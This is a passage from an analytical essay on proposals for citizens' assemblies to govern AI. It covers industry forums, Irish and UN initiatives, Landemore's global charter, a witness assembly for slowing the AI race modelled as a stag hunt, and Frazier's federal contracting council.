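OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme paid ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to build prototypes for collecting public views. Landemore advised the programme and thinks nothing on the scale of OpenAI's reach came of it. Her criticism counts for more because she was involved, but she is also judging the failure of a project she had hopes for.

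Meta has gathered the most participants for such forums. Its 2022 forum on bullying in virtual reality brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in small online groups, and two forums on generative AI in 2023 and 2024 had more than 1,000 each. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab was a partner in the first. In September 2025, the lab's associate director cited Meta's internal guidelines for its AI as an example of rules that a few people decide behind closed doors (Siu, 2025, *Let the Public Govern AI*). Coming from someone so close to the forums, that example suggests they had not settled how Meta writes such rules.

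Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, writes that Meta, then called Facebook, once put some of its policies to a vote of its users, but the scheme failed because of low turnout. A vote bound the company only if 30% of active users took part. In the last vote, in December 2012, fewer than 700,000 of about a billion took part. Most of them opposed the proposed changes, which included abolishing the votes, but Facebook went ahead anyway. The 30% threshold was practically out of reach, whereas British Columbia's proposal in 2005 only narrowly missed its threshold.

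### Requests for an assembly in Ireland and at the UN

Ireland has the most experience with national assemblies, and its parliament's Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence has twice asked for one on AI. The first request was one of 85 recommendations in the committee's first interim report in December 2025 (Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*). The second came in its second interim report on 9 June 2026. Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the committee's vice chair, James Geoghegan, who argued that AI would change every part of the economy and that earlier assemblies had built momentum for action. Geoghegan belongs to Fine Gael, which is in government, so he was asking his own party's ministers. The repeated request suggests that the first had not persuaded them.

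If Ireland follows its usual practice, parliament would pass a resolution that requires the government to reply to every recommendation. The question put to the assembly is a harder problem. Geoghegan wants it to cover AI, digitalisation and technology together, which is closer to the French climate package than to the abortion question. Ireland can decide how its schools, hospitals and police use AI, but it has little power over how companies train frontier models, because the European Commission enforces the EU's rules for those. If members asked for limits on training, the government would probably refer them to the Commission.

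Campaigners have also approached the United Nations, whose new Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together to discuss the subject. Citizens' Track on AI wants community assemblies and global citizen deliberation to have a regular place in such talks. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and it published recommendations for the next dialogue in July 2026. The British group Connected by Data, which acts as its interim secretariat, had earlier studied how a global assembly could work. The Living Library summarises the five models it set out:

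- Citizens review the results of AI summits and scientific reports.
- An independent global assembly takes up AI.
- Organisers hold a series of dialogues around the world.
- Participants contribute through an online process.
- Other deliberative processes add AI to their subjects.

The first of these comes closest to designed coupling, because it attaches citizens to an event where officials are already deciding what to say.

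*Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) describes a permanent global assembly that its organisers launched in New York in September 2024, with support from Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and others. It was to deal with climate change first and AI from early 2026. Patel directs the assembly, and Wilson runs an organisation that is helping to set it up. They argue that power over AI lies at the global level, so national assemblies address the wrong institutions. That is partly right, but AI companies and chips are also subject to national laws, and no global body can pass a law that binds them. An assembly attached to the UN dialogue would have the attention of many governments, but it would be advising a forum that doesn't legislate.

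### A charter with the force of the Universal Declaration

Landemore's August 2026 essay starts from this gap between where AI matters and who can make law. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023), Landemore, Sorota and Tang had already argued for lotteries in AI governance. Landemore still thinks a slow global process with assemblies in as many countries as possible would be best, but she doubts there is time, so she proposes three tiers, some of which would begin sooner than others.

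In the first tier, AI companies would use their own products to ask hundreds of millions of users what they want AI to do and what it should never do. Within months, models would summarise the answers, by region as well as globally, into a draft constitution. In the second tier, people would discuss and correct the draft together online, with AI facilitators. In the third, governments would hold local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible. A global assembly convened by the UN would ratify, amend or replace the text.

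No court could enforce the result. Landemore compares its force to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners cite and which makes violations embarrassing. She also proposes tougher penalties for states and companies that refuse to take part, including exclusion from joint safety research and from preferential access to computing power and chips.

The penalties are the weakest part of the proposal because they work only if somebody imposes them, and the United States and its companies control most of the advanced chips. A chip penalty could influence a medium-sized country that depends on American suppliers, but not the United States, whose companies build most of the leading models. The remaining pressure is reputation, which acts slowly. The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, but the two treaties that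 turned it into binding obligations took effect only in 1976. Landemore wants the first tier immediately because time may be short, yet she expects the charter to gain authority over decades.

She anticipates part of this. She concedes that states that signed the Universal Declaration violate it daily, but argues that a shared norm gives a coalition something to organise around, and that none exists now. This is a good reply if the charter does no harm, but a company that had hosted a global consultation might cite the charter to argue against a binding law proposed by a parliament.

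The first tier may also not represent humanity well. The three products she names, ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI, are not officially available in China, so a charter written through them would leave out most people in the second most important country for AI. She also cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 models with survey answers from 88 countries. It found that the models often expressed more extreme values than the average respondent and narrowed the range of moral views. Models that summarise humanity's answers could do the same. She argues that the slower tiers would correct the draft, as democracies corrected constitutions that men had written without women. But those corrections often took more than a century, and whoever writes the first draft usually sets the agenda for later discussion.

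### A witness for rivals who distrust each other

Seven weeks later, Landemore and Tang applied the idea of an assembly to a narrower problem, the speed of AI development. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow the improvement of its models, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) argue that the race would continue anyway, because each company fears the others and the American and Chinese governments fear each other.

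They see these races as a stag hunt, a problem that game theorists take from Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but any of them can catch a hare alone. Everyone prefers the stag, but a hunter who doubts the others will take the hare. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player does better by defecting, whatever the others do. The table gives invented payoffs for one AI company with one rival.

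| The company's choice | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 4 | 0 |
| Race, in a stag hunt | 3 | 3 |
| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 1 |

If the company thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 4*p* on average. In the stag hunt, racing is worth 3, so the company should slow down if *p* is above 75%. Raising its confidence from 60% to 80% would therefore change its decision to slowing down, with no penalty needed. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth 1 + 4*p*, which is always more than 4*p*, so greater confidence doesn't change its decision. The stag hunt gets harder with more rivals. If the company had five, and each kept its word with an independent probability of 90%, all five would do so only 59% of the time.

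Landemore and Tang conclude that the companies and governments need assurance rather than coercion, and that assurance requires verification and a witness every party believes. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators employee-like access, which could provide the verification. But the companies engage these evaluators and define the risk thresholds they apply, so rival companies have little reason to trust their reports, and rival governments have even less. Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly as the witness, one that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of companies and governments.

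Lafont's objection to binding assemblies is weaker here, because the assembly would act as a witness, which has to be honest but which nobody has to obey. She accepts that outsiders can trust members' motives, and denies only that they should obey members' judgement. But members could not inspect a computer cluster themselves and would depend on the evaluators' reports. The assembly could therefore vouch for the evaluators' independence and the fairness of the thresholds, but hardly for the facts. The American and Chinese governments would probably rely on their own inspectors and intelligence services to establish those.

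The argument depends even more on whether the race is a stag hunt. Landemore and Tang think it is, because a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. The value of a lead therefore depends on how likely ruin is. In the invented example, suppose a company that races alone gains 5 if things go well and nothing if they go badly. Racing alone is then worth less than the 4 from a shared slowdown only if the chance of ruin is above 20%. A company that puts the chance at 5% is in a prisoner's dilemma, and will race even if it is assured that the others will slow down. Expert estimates of the risk differ by more than the gap between 5% and 20%, so some companies may be in a stag hunt while others are in a prisoner's dilemma.

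President Trump talks as if he were in the second. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, quotes his reason for refusing a slowdown, that "whoever wins AI, wins". Hendrix also compares five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The questions differed, so the exact level of support is unclear. But a government that resists a majority of its voters might not yield to an assembly that reached the same conclusion. An assembly could add a specific proposal and the reasons for it, which polls lack, and these might help legislators who already want a slowdown.

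### Federal contracts as the sanction

Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, has the most concrete mechanism of the three. He would make the US government, as a customer, carry out an assembly's decision. It works as follows:

1. A lottery picks a representative council of 100 people for two-year terms. They spend three months learning about AI before they start.
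2. AI companies, research organisations and members of the public submit constitutions for AI models. A public submission needs 100,000 electronic signatures.
3. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests models, analyses the submissions for gaps and undue risks.
4. The council selects three constitutions. It does not write any.
5. Federal agencies buy only models that companies have trained to follow one of the three.
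6. The selection lasts two years. If models change so much that a constitution no longer works, CAISI can call the council back early with suggested amendments.

Companies could ignore the council and give up the contracts. Frazier expects that few would, and that private customers would come to prefer models that meet the federal standard. In the terms used for parliaments, the agencies are bound to enact the council's decisions, but companies have no obligation to follow them. The proposal therefore avoids the question of whether a council chosen by lottery can make law for private firms.

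Choosing among finished texts suits lay members because it asks them which values a model should follow, but it also limits them severely. Three large companies could submit their existing constitutions, and if the council picked those, nothing would change except that the companies could advertise public approval. Frazier's design needs a strong public submission, and few groups outside the industry could write one, test it on a model and collect 100,000 signatures. Government and industry experts would also compile the training materials, which gives the companies a second way to influence the council.

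The strength of the sanction depends on how much the contracts are worth to a company. A company that earns 1% of its revenue from federal agencies, for example, would lose little by forgoing those contracts, unless the standard spread to private customers as Frazier hopes. Step 5 also assumes that someone can tell whether a model follows its constitution. CAISI would evaluate models trained under each text, but a model can pass tests and behave differently in use.

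The weakest part of Frazier's plan is its dependence on the government. Congress or the president would have to adopt the rule, and a later administration could withdraw it or weaken CAISI, whose staff decide when the council meets early. The constitutional rule on appointments that poses a problem for Guerrero's legislatures might also let an official refuse the council's choice. Frazier calls his plan a sketch and says it may have fatal flaws. He defends the general approach by noting that Congress has been slow to legislate on AI and that many Americans distrust it. Those are reasons a new body might be useful, but the plan may need the same Congress to create it.

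### Who would have to do what

The table uses the three senses of "binding" for each attempt and proposal. For the proposals, it describes what their advocates want.

| Attempt or proposal | Convener | Who is bound, and in which sense | Sanction | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's online assembly | Digital ministry | Nobody | None | Held in March 2024, anti-fraud act passed in July |
| Belgian panel on AI | Belgian government during its EU presidency | Nobody | None | Held in early 2024 |
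| European panel on democratic resilience | European Commission | Nobody | None | 23 recommendations delivered |
| Calls for comment in Australia, the US and Colombia | National governments | Nobody | None | Closed in 2023 and 2024 |
| Public constitution for an AI model | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | Nobody | None | Tested in 2023, company wrote its 2026 text itself |
| Democratic Inputs to AI | OpenAI | Nobody | None | Ten teams funded in 2023 |
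| Community forums | Meta, with Stanford | Nobody | None | Held in 2022, 2023 and 2024 |
| Irish assembly on AI | Irish parliament and government | Government, to reply (if it follows earlier assemblies) | Criticism in parliament and the press | Committee asked in December 2025 and June 2026 |
| Citizens' Track | Campaign groups, at the UN dialogue | Nobody so far | None | Recommendations published in July 2026 |
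| Global charter (Landemore) | AI companies first, then governments and the UN | States and companies, morally but not legally | Loss of reputation, exclusion from research and chip supplies | Proposed in August 2026 |
| Independent assembly as witness (Landemore and Tang) | Independent of companies and governments | Nobody, since assurance replaces obligation | Rivals see a breach and resume racing | Proposed in September 2026 |
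| Council that selects constitutions (Frazier) | US federal government | Federal agencies, to enact through their purchasing | Companies that opt out lose federal contracts | Proposed in June 2026 |
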